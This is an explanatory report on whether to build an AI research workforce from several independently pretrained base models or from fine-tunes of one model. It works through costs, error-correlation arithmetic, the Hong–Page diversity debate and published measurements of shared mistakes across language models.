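# Several base models or several fine-tunes of one: how to diversify an AI research workforce

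## What is the choice between several base models and several fine-tunes?

AI companies increasingly use their own models as researchers. An AI research workforce is a large set of AI agents that propose experiments, run them and judge the results. The simplest way to staff one is to run many copies of the same model, but the copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. A developer that wants more variety can train several base models separately from scratch, or train one strong general model and fine-tune it into several specialists. Separate base models cost more, and it is not obvious that their ideas and mistakes differ more.

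Many people who expect AI to improve itself picture a million Ilyas on a server, all having different ideas. In November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of GPT-3 and co-founder of the AI company SSI, what copies of him would add. Sutskever did not know, but expected diminishing returns, "because you want people who think differently rather than the same". He attributed the close resemblance between rival companies' language models to pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Everyone pretrains on much the same data, he said, so everyone gets much the same base model, the network this stage produces. He thought differences begin to show in reinforcement learning and other post-training, because different people design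 it differently.

Sutskever favors variety but doubts that a second base model provides it. If independently pretrained bases come out nearly alike, a developer would gain little variety by paying for a second one and would do better to spend the money on post-training. But he was stating a belief in an interview and cited no measurements. His doubt also concerns bases pretrained on the same data, and a developer could deliberately use different data. The differentiation he describes is between companies, whereas the same people may well design all the post-training within one company. Earlier in the interview, he suspected that such people take inspiration from the tests they want the model to do well on at release. If rivals chase the same tests, post-training could also make their models more alike.

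In 2024, a year before that interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the cheaper kind of workforce, built from one model, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with the resources used to train it now running millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work separately or together, "perhaps with different subpopulations fine-tuned to be especially good at particular tasks". He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and used the image again in January 2026 to warn of a national security threat, Fortune (2026) reported. The essay gives the specialist groups only half a sentence, qualified by "perhaps", and the fine-tuning is meant to improve skill at particular tasks, not to widen the range of ideas. Amodei also allows that powerful AI might involve several interacting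 models, but the essay does not discuss whether to use a second base model.

### How a frontier model is made

In pretraining, a network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise the probability of the true next token. The pretraining loss is the average of −log p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token, and lower is better. A base model with a low loss has learned a great deal about the world, because predicting text well requires it, but it hasn't yet been trained to answer questions or carry a task through to the end. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that the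 many other techniques in use mostly harness it.

Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) describes the RL stage as teaching a model to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Each model that post-training produces is a fine-tune, and one base model can have any number of them.

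Post-training can make a base model much stronger. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base as GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone. According to Ben Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. But each of these models was meant to replace the last, so they don't show whether post-training can make two equally strong fine-tunes think differently from each other.

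The costs follow from this sequence. A copy needs no training, so the developer just loads the same weights onto more chips and pays for the electricity and hardware time. A new base has to be pretrained from the start, which takes large amounts of compute and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. OpenAI increased its pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Pretraining is also a bet. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says companies run so many smaller experiments first because they want to be sure of the algorithm before they commit to the long run.

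Fine-tunes fall somewhere in between, and their cost varies widely. In *Athanor*, Yufa Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents post-train a small open base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to the level of its vendor's post-trained version. That took 104 hours and about $12,000, including the cost of running the agents. Frontier models are vastly larger, and post-training them may no longer be cheaper than pretraining. Citing talk on Twitter, Sutskever told Patel that companies now use more compute for RL than for pretraining.

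A little algebra shows why that rumor matters. Write P for the cost of pretraining and T for the cost of post-training one model. Then k fine-tunes of one base cost P + kT, while k models with a base each cost k(P + T), which is (k − 1)P more. When T is tiny, two separately pretrained models cost almost twice as much as two fine-tunes. When T equals P the ratio is only 4 to 3. Heavy post-training therefore makes a shared base less of a bargain in proportion, although the sum saved stays the same. (Fine-tunes can also share most of their post-training and part ways late, which brings their cost down again.)

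A developer that wants a second base model of comparable strength to its newest one needs a second recent pretraining run, because last year's base now falls behind quickly. Ajeya Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times faster. At that pace, AI researchers built on an old base would soon be much weaker than those built on a new one.

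### The options, from cheapest to dearest

The easiest way to get different work from copies of one model is to rely on chance. The software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two copies with the same prompt soon write different things. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. If the model gives token i a raw score z, the chance of drawing it is proportional to exp(z/τ), and a higher temperature τ evens out the odds. Some products already use this variation. In Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, several instances work on the same task. Chance alone can produce substantial disagreement. In *Co-RL* (2026), exactly one of two identical models was right on 19–25% of problems, compared with 29–31% for two models from different families. But chance does not give the copies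 different outlooks. Patel wanted AI scientists to have different prejudices, as human ones do, and complained that raising the temperature only produces gibberish.

The next way to diversify copies is to give them different prompts and assignments, which changes what each copy reads and where it looks but leaves its weights alone. Claude Research, another of Epoch AI's examples, gives different subtasks to different agents. Without such differences, copies often make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running one model, that came online together to build a game; 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. In another trial, agents were free to choose something impressive to make, and over half chose a ray tracer or a self-hosting compiler.

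Agents running the same model can produce more varied work if they are given different assignments. Anthropic let 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, free to choose their own targets and to talk on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws. A smaller group of agents on the same model, working independently and each told which part of the code to search, found 21 with about a quarter as many tokens. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the smaller group caught nine that the larger one had missed. When agents built a game, telling them which sorts of team to form barely changed how well they coordinated or how good the game was, but the variety of their ideas wasn't measured.

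Fine-tuning one base model several times is the first option that changes the weights. The developer can train each fine-tune on different examples or problems, or with a different grader, to produce something like the specialist groups Amodei had in mind. All of the fine-tunes still start from the same pretrained knowledge.

A developer that trains several base models can vary that starting point too. The models can differ in their data, their architecture or only the random seed for training, and each needs its own post-training.

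The last option is to use models from other developers. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) tested a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini on nine optimization tasks. Every team built on a single model failed completely on at least one task, while the mixed team never did. If the options were ordered only by dollar cost, this one would come earlier, because a rival has already paid for the pretraining and rents the model out by the token. It comes last for a company at the frontier because the company has to show a competitor its unpublished research and cannot inspect or retrain the models it rents.

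A developer can build its AI research workforce from several fine-tunes of one base model, which makes a single-base team, or from models descended from two or more bases it has pretrained independently, which makes a mixed-base team. Copies that differ only by chance, prompt or assignment are the lower baseline, because a developer gets that much variety almost free and any more expensive option has to beat it. Models from other developers are the upper baseline. They differ in data, staff and methods, so if even they make the same mistakes, two bases from one company are unlikely to do better. They are also the easiest models for outsiders to test, but they are an imperfect stand-in for several bases from one developer. A result from mixing Claude with Gemini probably overstates what one company would gain from pretraining twice.

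### What variety is for

A research workforce needs cognitive diversity, which here means differences in the ideas agents propose and the mistakes they make, rather than in their style or wording. Ideas and mistakes should be considered separately because variety serves a different purpose for each.

One reason to diversify a research workforce is that some researchers may find what others miss. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists knew of it in the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone saw that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes. He infers from cases like this that many more talented, creative researchers could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more. That follows only if the extra researchers look in different places. If a million copies of a model all overlook the same clue, they work faster than one copy but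 are no more likely to notice it.

The other job is to catch errors that the others share. Suppose an agent draws a wrong conclusion from one experiment in ten, and a second agent that reviews its work would be wrong equally often. If their mistakes are unrelated, a wrong conclusion gets past review in one experiment in a hundred. If they are wrong on the same experiments, the review catches nothing and the rate stays at one in ten. Where a real team falls between those figures depends on error correlation, which is how much more often two models are wrong together than their accuracy alone would produce. Anthropic warns of the same problem on a larger scale. When one agent makes a bad decision, many similar agents are likely to make it too, which turns an isolated problem into a systemic one.

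The four agents in Zhou and colleagues' campaign, all copies of Claude Opus 5.5, left both jobs undone. Within the first hour they were all building on the same public collection of reasoning examples, and they tried few alternatives afterwards. They were good at spotting training data with the wrong format, length or difficulty, but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. The agents still reached their goal, and the alternatives they did try scored worse, so their early agreement may have been partly good judgment. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless call the small number of different ideas the clearest limit they saw, and trace it to four copies starting from the same prior. They did not run a team with different base models on the task, so it is unclear how much of the sameness came from the shared weights and how much from the task itself.

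An agent used to generate ideas can be wrong most of the time, provided experiments take little enough time and compute to weed out the failures. A reviewer has to be right where its colleagues are wrong, and being different doesn't help if it is also less competent. Using several base models and using several fine-tunes may not work equally well for both roles. A fine-tune trained to look for faulty data might have caught what the four copies overlooked, even without any new ideas about the recipe. But a false belief that the base model picked up in pretraining may survive in every fine-tune made from it and, if Sutskever is right about the data, in the second base model as well.

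## How much is variety worth to a research workforce?

Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much a second base model can add to a research workforce, and how good it has to be to add anything. The figures use assumed inputs and do not describe any real team. Judging results and searching for ideas need separate calculations, because a team judging results can average its members' opinions, while a team looking for ideas needs only one very good idea.

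### Averaging many judgments

Suppose a developer spreads N agents evenly over K base models. The agents all estimate the same quantity, such as how much a new training recipe would improve a model, and the team uses their average. Each agent's error has variance σ², so σ is its typical size. The correlation between two agents' errors is ρw if they share a base model and ρb if they don't.

To get the variance of the average, add up the covariances of all N² ordered pairs of agents and divide by N². Each agent paired with itself contributes σ². The N(N/K − 1) pairs on the same base contribute ρwσ² each, and the N(N − N/K) pairs on different bases contribute ρbσ² each. The result is

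σ²[ρb + (ρw − ρb)/K + (1 − ρw)/N].

Adding agents shrinks only the last term, which is one reason extra copies soon stop helping. Adding bases shrinks the middle term. The first term comes from mistakes that all the bases share, so adding more agents or more bases of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

Plausible values are ρw = 0.8 and ρb = 0.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) estimated correlations of about 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.6–0.7 between companies on one broad test of knowledge, although the OpenAI models may not all share a base. With these values, the variance for a very large team is 0.80σ² with one base, 0.70σ² with two and 0.65σ² with four, and it never falls below 0.60σ² however many bases are added. The second base brings half of the improvement possible from adding bases, but the typical error, which is the square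 root of the variance, falls by only about 6%. Extra copies help even less, since two agents, one from each base, already match the 0.80σ² of an unlimited number of copies of one model.

Yes-or-no judgments have a similar floor. In the model that Turkmen and colleagues use, each agent has a hidden score on each question, drawn from a normal distribution, and answers wrongly when the score falls below a threshold. The scores of any two agents have correlation ρ. If each agent is wrong with probability ε, then even the best way of combining infinitely many answers is wrong with probability

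Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With agents that are each wrong 20% of the time and ρ = 0.8, an endless supply of copies is still wrong 17.3% of the time. Splitting the copies evenly over two bases has the same effect on a majority vote as lowering ρ to 0.7, and the error rate falls to 15.7%.

### How much weaker can the second base be?

These sums assume two equally good bases. Now let the second base's errors be s times as large as the first's. With a large team split evenly between them, the variance of the average is

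σ²[ρw + ρw s² + 2ρb s]/4.

A team built only on the first base has an error variance of ρwσ². With the same correlations as before, an evenly weighted team of both bases matches this when s² + 1.5s − 3 = 0, so s is about 1.14. Adding the second base therefore stops helping an evenly weighted team once the second base's errors are about 14% larger than the first's, and beyond that it increases the team's error.

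A developer that knows how good each base is can do better by giving the weaker one less weight. Giving the second base some weight helps as long as the covariance between its errors and the first base's, ρb s σ², is smaller than the first base's own variance, ρwσ². That holds until s reaches ρw/ρb, or 1.33. At s = 1.14, where even weighting gains nothing, the best weighting gives the second base a quarter of the weight and reduces the variance to 0.77σ². But the developer has to estimate s and both correlations, and a new research question has no known answers yet to check against.

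The benefit is even smaller if one budget has to pay for both pretraining runs, because each base is then weaker than the single base the developer could have had. If the errors of both are s times as large, the variance is 0.70s²σ², which returns to 0.80σ² at s = 1.07. Errors only 7% larger are therefore enough to cancel the whole benefit.

A team can easily lose accuracy by favoring variety too heavily, as Turkmen and colleagues found when they built teams from 12 models to answer medical questions. The five most accurate models together were wrong 17.0% of the time. A selection rule that weighed accuracy against the full pattern of shared errors reduced this to 16.3% with five models. A cruder rule, which penalized models for giving the same answers as those already chosen, levelled off at around 17.3%. It had added weak models early, including one that was right 66.8% of the time, compared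 with 83.1% for the best model.

### Searching for the best idea

For search, let σ² be the variance in the quality of ideas and keep the same correlations. Ideas from one base tend to be good or bad together on a given problem, because the base either learned something relevant in pretraining or didn't. An idea's quality then has three parts. One is common to both bases and has variance 0.6σ², one is common to all ideas from the same base and has variance 0.2σ², and one is specific to the idea and also has variance 0.2σ².

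If 1,000 ideas come from one base, only the last part differs between them. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best idea is expected to be √0.2 × 3.24σ, or 1.45σ, above the mean. With 500 ideas from each of two bases, the largest draw on each side averages only 3.04, so each base's best idea is expected to be 1.36σ above the mean. But the team can take the better of the two, and one base will usually suit the problem more than the other. Each base's best idea varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of about 0.48σ. If the two vary independently, the better one exceeds their mean by 0.48σ/√π on average, or 0.27σ. The best idea from two bases is therefore expected to be 1.63σ above the mean, 0.18σ higher than from one base.

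One base would need about 4,300 ideas to do as well as two bases do with 1,000. Using two bases therefore saves a lot of compute when testing each idea takes a large training run. If tests need little compute, the developer can generate more ideas instead.

The gain shrinks quickly if the second base is weaker. If its ideas are 0.25σ worse on average, an even split gains only 0.07σ, and if they are about 0.5σ worse, the split gains nothing over taking all 1,000 ideas from the first base. If paying for two bases makes both worse, a loss of 0.18σ each is enough to cancel the gain. These figures also assume that the team can recognize its best idea. If it relies on agents with shared blind spots to choose, they may well discard an idea that only the second base could have produced.

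### Where fine-tunes fit in

Fine-tunes lower ρw in the same formulas. If all the agents on a base are copies, ρw is the correlation between copies, which is 0.8 in the example. If they are split equally among F fine-tunes, with correlation ρf between different fine-tunes, then ρw in a large team becomes ρf + (0.8 − ρf)/F. With ρf = 0.7, two fine-tunes lower ρw to 0.75, and a great many lower it to close to 0.70, which for judging is as good as two bases staffed by copies.

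| Large team, split evenly | Variance of the average | Wrong majority votes, if each agent is wrong 20% of the time | Expected best of 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.80σ² | 17.3% | 1.45σ |
| Two fine-tunes of one base (correlation 0.7) | 0.75σ² | 16.6% | 1.56σ |
| Two bases (correlation 0.6) | 0.70σ² | 15.7% | 1.63σ |

Fine-tuning also makes a second base less useful. In a large team, going from one base to two reduces the variance by (ρw − ρb)/2, which shrinks as fine-tuning lowers ρw. If fine-tuning alone could bring ρw down to 0.6, the value of ρb, a second base would not improve the team's judgment. But when two specialized fine-tunes are weighted evenly and have a correlation of 0.7, the second stops helping once its errors are about 7% larger than the first's, which is half the margin allowed for a second base.

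### Disagreement is not a goal in itself

The link between disagreement and error holds for any set of predictors whose outputs are averaged. It dates from 1994, when Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived what people now call the ambiguity decomposition. Let f be the true value, Vᵢ the prediction of network i, wᵢ its weight (the weights sum to one) and V the weighted average of the predictions. Then

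(f − V)² = Σ wᵢ(f − Vᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ − V)².

The team's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the ambiguity, which is the spread of their predictions around the team's own. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. In the worked example, the members' average squared error is always σ². The ambiguity is 0.2σ² with one base model and 0.3σ² with two, so the team's squared error is 0.80σ² and 0.70σ² respectively, as found earlier.

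A developer can measure the ambiguity, or disagreement among agents, without knowing any true answers. Where agents disagree widely, their average error must be at least as large as the disagreement, so those questions are good ones to test by experiment. Close agreement proves much less, because the agents may all be wrong together.

Krogh and Vedelsby wanted the networks in a team to disagree, provided that their individual errors did not grow. They tested one way to do this by training five small networks on different but overlapping subsets drawn from the same 200 examples. Seeing less data should have made each network a little worse but increased the disagreement between them. With 40 examples held back from each network, the team did no better than when all five networks saw everything. They also found that a network can be so poor, or so similar to the rest, that its best weight in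 the team is zero, as happens to the second base at s = 1.33.

A developer generally can't increase the second term of the decomposition while holding the first fixed, because both depend on the same predictions (Romaniega, 2023, *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*). In the paper's example with two predictors, ambiguity more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, but the team's squared error rises more than fortyfold because the predictors move apart by moving away from the truth.

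### Can a diverse team beat a more able one?

The best-known argument that a varied team can beat a team of the ablest individuals comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They placed 2,000 points on a circle, gave each a random value between 0 and 100, and had simulated agents search for high values. Each agent had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value. When it got stuck, the next member of its team carried on from there. The ten best individual agents reached 92.56 on average as a team, while ten agents picked at random reached 94.53. The best agents used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The random team's members were also nearly as good individually, averaging 85.6 on their own in one typical run, against 87.1 for the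 best ten.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem under four assumptions: no agent ever makes a solution worse, no agent always finds the best solution, every other solution has some agent that can improve on it, and one agent is better on average than each of the others. With probability one, there is then a team size and a larger pool size for which a randomly drawn team beats a team of the best agents in the pool.

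In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have equal value, because agents may then swap one for the other and never reach the best. Ruling out ties corrects it. Suppose there are six different agents. If you draw 50 at random, allowing repeats, the team will almost certainly include all six. If you draw 10,000 and keep the best 50, you get 50 copies of the top agent. In the model, every copy gets stuck at the same point, so those 50 do no better than one. The random team wins simply because it contains the top agent and the five others. Employers can't hire copies of the same applicant, so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

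An AI developer can clone its researchers, so that objection doesn't apply. The theorem compares copies of the best agent with a mixture that includes it, which is close to the choice a developer faces. Its assumption about copies is harder to defend. Romaniega notes that the assumption makes a million Einsteins equal to one, and that the result is no longer guaranteed if copies can divide the work or improve on each other's attempts. The assumption corresponds to ρw = 1 in the variance formula. Real copies of a model are more useful than this implies, because they draw their words at random and can take different assignments.

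Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) respond to Thompson's critique in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, citing Page and Daniel Kuehn for the view that the problem of ties is easy to fix and that the other objections do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. Romaniega disagrees that ties are easy to fix, because a rule for choosing between two tied solutions doesn't help if no agent can get from either of them to the best one. Thompson also reran the simulation and found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team, so she credited the result to randomness. Grim and colleagues answer that other diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

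Grim and colleagues' rerun on 1,000 random landscapes supports the original finding: the random team did better in 97.6% of cases. But they doubt that the finding concerns ability at all. In Hong and Page's landscape, neighboring points have unrelated values, so an agent that does best on one landscape has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore call such agents the luckiest, not the most expert. When they smoothed the landscape so that nearby points had similar values, skill carried over between problems, and teams of the best agents usually won. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* likewise links the extra diversity of random teams to rugged problems and many possible search methods.

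Frontier models resemble the experts more than the lucky agents, since a model that is much better at one kind of research task is usually better at many. That counts against adding a clearly weaker base just for variety. But research at the edge of current knowledge may be rugged, with promising ideas next to useless ones, and a different base that is nearly as good could be valuable there.

The value of variety also depends on how much damage a bad suggestion can do. Hong and Page's agents see the true value of every solution they try and never accept a worse one. Romaniega proves an opposite theorem, in which the able team always reaches the best solution and the diverse team sometimes does not. The diverse team includes one agent that makes one solution worse, and a disagreement between two members ends the search. Romaniega's conclusion follows from its assumptions about as directly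 as Hong and Page's does from theirs. Still, the difference between the two theorems fits the earlier point that a team can tolerate erratic members only where quick experiments eliminate their bad ideas.

None of this predicts how much a particular team would gain from diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, found the Hong–Page models inadequate for telling when diversity beats ability, though diversity may sometimes do so. *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (Barrett, 2025) defends the theorem's relevance to democracies against critics who dismiss it. The evidence from people is mixed too. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, an earlier experiment confirmed the prediction when participants guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people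 worked on an abstract statistical problem.

### Why strong models lose by being made to disagree

For decades, machine learning engineers improved teams of small decision trees by training each tree on different data, which made the team more accurate even though each tree was less so. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether encouraging diversity also helps teams of neural networks that classify images. They trained nearly 600 teams, mostly of four networks each, and changed the training objective to reward or penalize disagreement between the networks. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 teams of small networks. Among 134 teams of large networks, it made 61% worse and caused no significant change in 29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the strongest reward they tried lowered a team's accuracy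 from 71.5% to 70.2%.

Rewarding disagreement harms strong networks because most of their answers are already right. A classifier divides a total probability of one among the possible labels, and a strong network usually puts nearly all of it on the right label. If every member does this, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less sure of the right label. The reward would do no harm if it affected only mistakes, but the training process has no way to identify those in advance. Abe and colleagues checked the images on which the reward had increased disagreement most, and found that an ordinary team would have classified most of them correctly. Small networks are wrong or unsure more often, so the reward does them less harm.

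A developer that trains fine-tunes to contradict one another on questions with a known answer risks the same loss. The risk is smaller when agents estimate a quantity, because one agent's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues confirmed that large networks trained to predict numbers can benefit from having their predictions pushed apart. The risk of loss is also less relevant to the search for ideas, which may have many good answers.

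Independently pretrained bases are a different case because they differ without being deliberately made worse. The study's closest equivalent is a comparison of over 1,000 teams of separately trained networks. At the same average strength, teams that mixed architectures did slightly better than teams with only one. But stronger networks made increasingly similar predictions, and replacing a team's members with stronger ones helped far more than mixing architectures did. These networks were image classifiers much smaller than today's language models, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. The pattern still agrees with the break-even arithmetic, in which a second base is worth adding only if it is nearly as good as the first.

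## How different are the mistakes of independently pretrained models?

Separately pretrained language models make many of the same mistakes. The overlap is usually somewhat smaller between models with different developers or architectures, but most of it remains. Among the strongest models, changing the developer sometimes makes no measurable difference. The worked example in the previous section used an error correlation of 0.6 between two base models. Published figures range from about 0.1 to 0.8, partly because researchers measure different things and partly because some tests make even unrelated models look similar.

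### Two ways to measure shared mistakes

The simplest way to compare two models' mistakes is to count how often they gave the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this for multiple-choice tests. On a question with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones agree a third of the time. But this measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong on the same question, which matters more to a team whose members check each other's work.

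Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called κp that covers both. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that they would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Its average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. Independent models would agree at a rate of

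c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)m,

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). Then

κp = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and are fully confident in every answer. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Then κp is 0.40 if both are wrong on 12% of the questions, and 0.03 if both are wrong on only 4%. Kim and colleagues' measure is 60% in both cases. But if the second model reviewed the first one's answers, it would miss 60% of the mistakes in the first case and only 20%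 in the second.

### What a different developer or architecture changes

Kim and colleagues analyzed two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Chance agreement was lower there because most questions had ten options.

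A regression estimated how much each shared trait adds to this agreement with the others held fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer adds 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture adds 7.6. Two typical models that share neither agree on about 40% of their joint errors, so two that share both agree on about 54%. Choosing models that differ in both therefore removes about a third of the agreement above chance. On HELM, where the architecture of many models is secret, sharing a developer adds only 2.2 points. Among 20 models that rated job applicants, the developer effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

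These effects come closest to measuring the benefit of a new base, but only roughly. Models with the same architecture may share no weights, but the Hugging Face list includes many fine-tunes that individuals made from a company's base. The 7.6-point effect is therefore an average over fine-tunes of one base and separately pretrained models with the same architecture, and it probably understates how alike the fine-tunes are. The 6.6-point effect applies to models from different developers, so a company that pretrains its own second base shouldn't expect it.

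Accuracy can matter more than either trait. On HELM, when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree about 14 percentage points more often when both are wrong, which is six times the effect of a shared developer. On Hugging Face the increase is 5 points. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with κp. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. A frontier developer would be choosing between two very accurate base models, so their mistakes would probably differ less than those of an average pair on a leaderboard.

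### How much of the agreement comes from the questions?

A multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong option can make models agree even if they have little else in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions were unfair. A few depended on a document the models had not received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. On others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and models tended to choose a more concrete option instead.

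The 15 models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. This comparison puts voting at a disadvantage, because the vote gave equal weight to every model, including one that was right on only 57.7%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is poor evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" answers that voting fails to recover. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

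Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for tempting wrong options in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly wrong answers to each question concentrate on the same option. After this correction, the typical pair still scored about 0.14 across ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction also cancels any misconception that all the models share, which a research team would still suffer from. It doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, and hard questions make models fail together even when nothing else connects them.

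Numerical estimates avoid both problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions whose answers people can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers before showing any model the others' answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high counts as +1. Difficulty alone would not make these errors correlate, because the models would miss in different directions. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but their average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60–0.69 after that trend was removed. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different ones.

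These values are close to the 0.8 and 0.6 assumed earlier, and slightly more favorable to adding a second base. With them, the formula for averaged judgments gives a 9% cut in the typical error from using two equally good bases instead of one, compared with 6% before. In the experiment, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams made from each of the five alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than the best single-model team. The models were small, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and frontier models may differ from one another more or less than these did.

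Errors look even more correlated in forecasts of real events, which also have no answer options, but at least part of that correlation comes from how error is measured. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.74–0.82, compared with the 0.1–0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error contains the same outcome, and that alone makes the errors correlate. Suppose 40% of the events happen, which gives the outcome a variance of 0.24, and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors would still correlate at 0.24/(0.24 + 0.0625), or 0.79.

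Spiro's correlations imply that averaging the three models would help little, because averaging can't remove luck from the outcome. They don't show that the models reason similarly, and the comparison with people means little unless the human figure was calculated the same way. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

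Programming problems provide another test without tempting options. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems and let groups of five programs vote on the output. Groups written by a single model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for groups from several models. The single-model groups were still right more often (94% vs. 91%), perhaps because strong models wrote more of them.

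Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models made more distinctive mistakes than weaker ones, the reverse of what Kim and Goel found. The finding that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises may therefore be partly a product of multiple-choice tests. But most of these models were well behind the frontier by 2026, so the result doesn't show whether the best models follow the same pattern.

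### Measurements on frontier models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For three Gemini models, the average was 0.42. When all six models were analyzed together, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models, so the errors of models from different developers were not measurably more independent.

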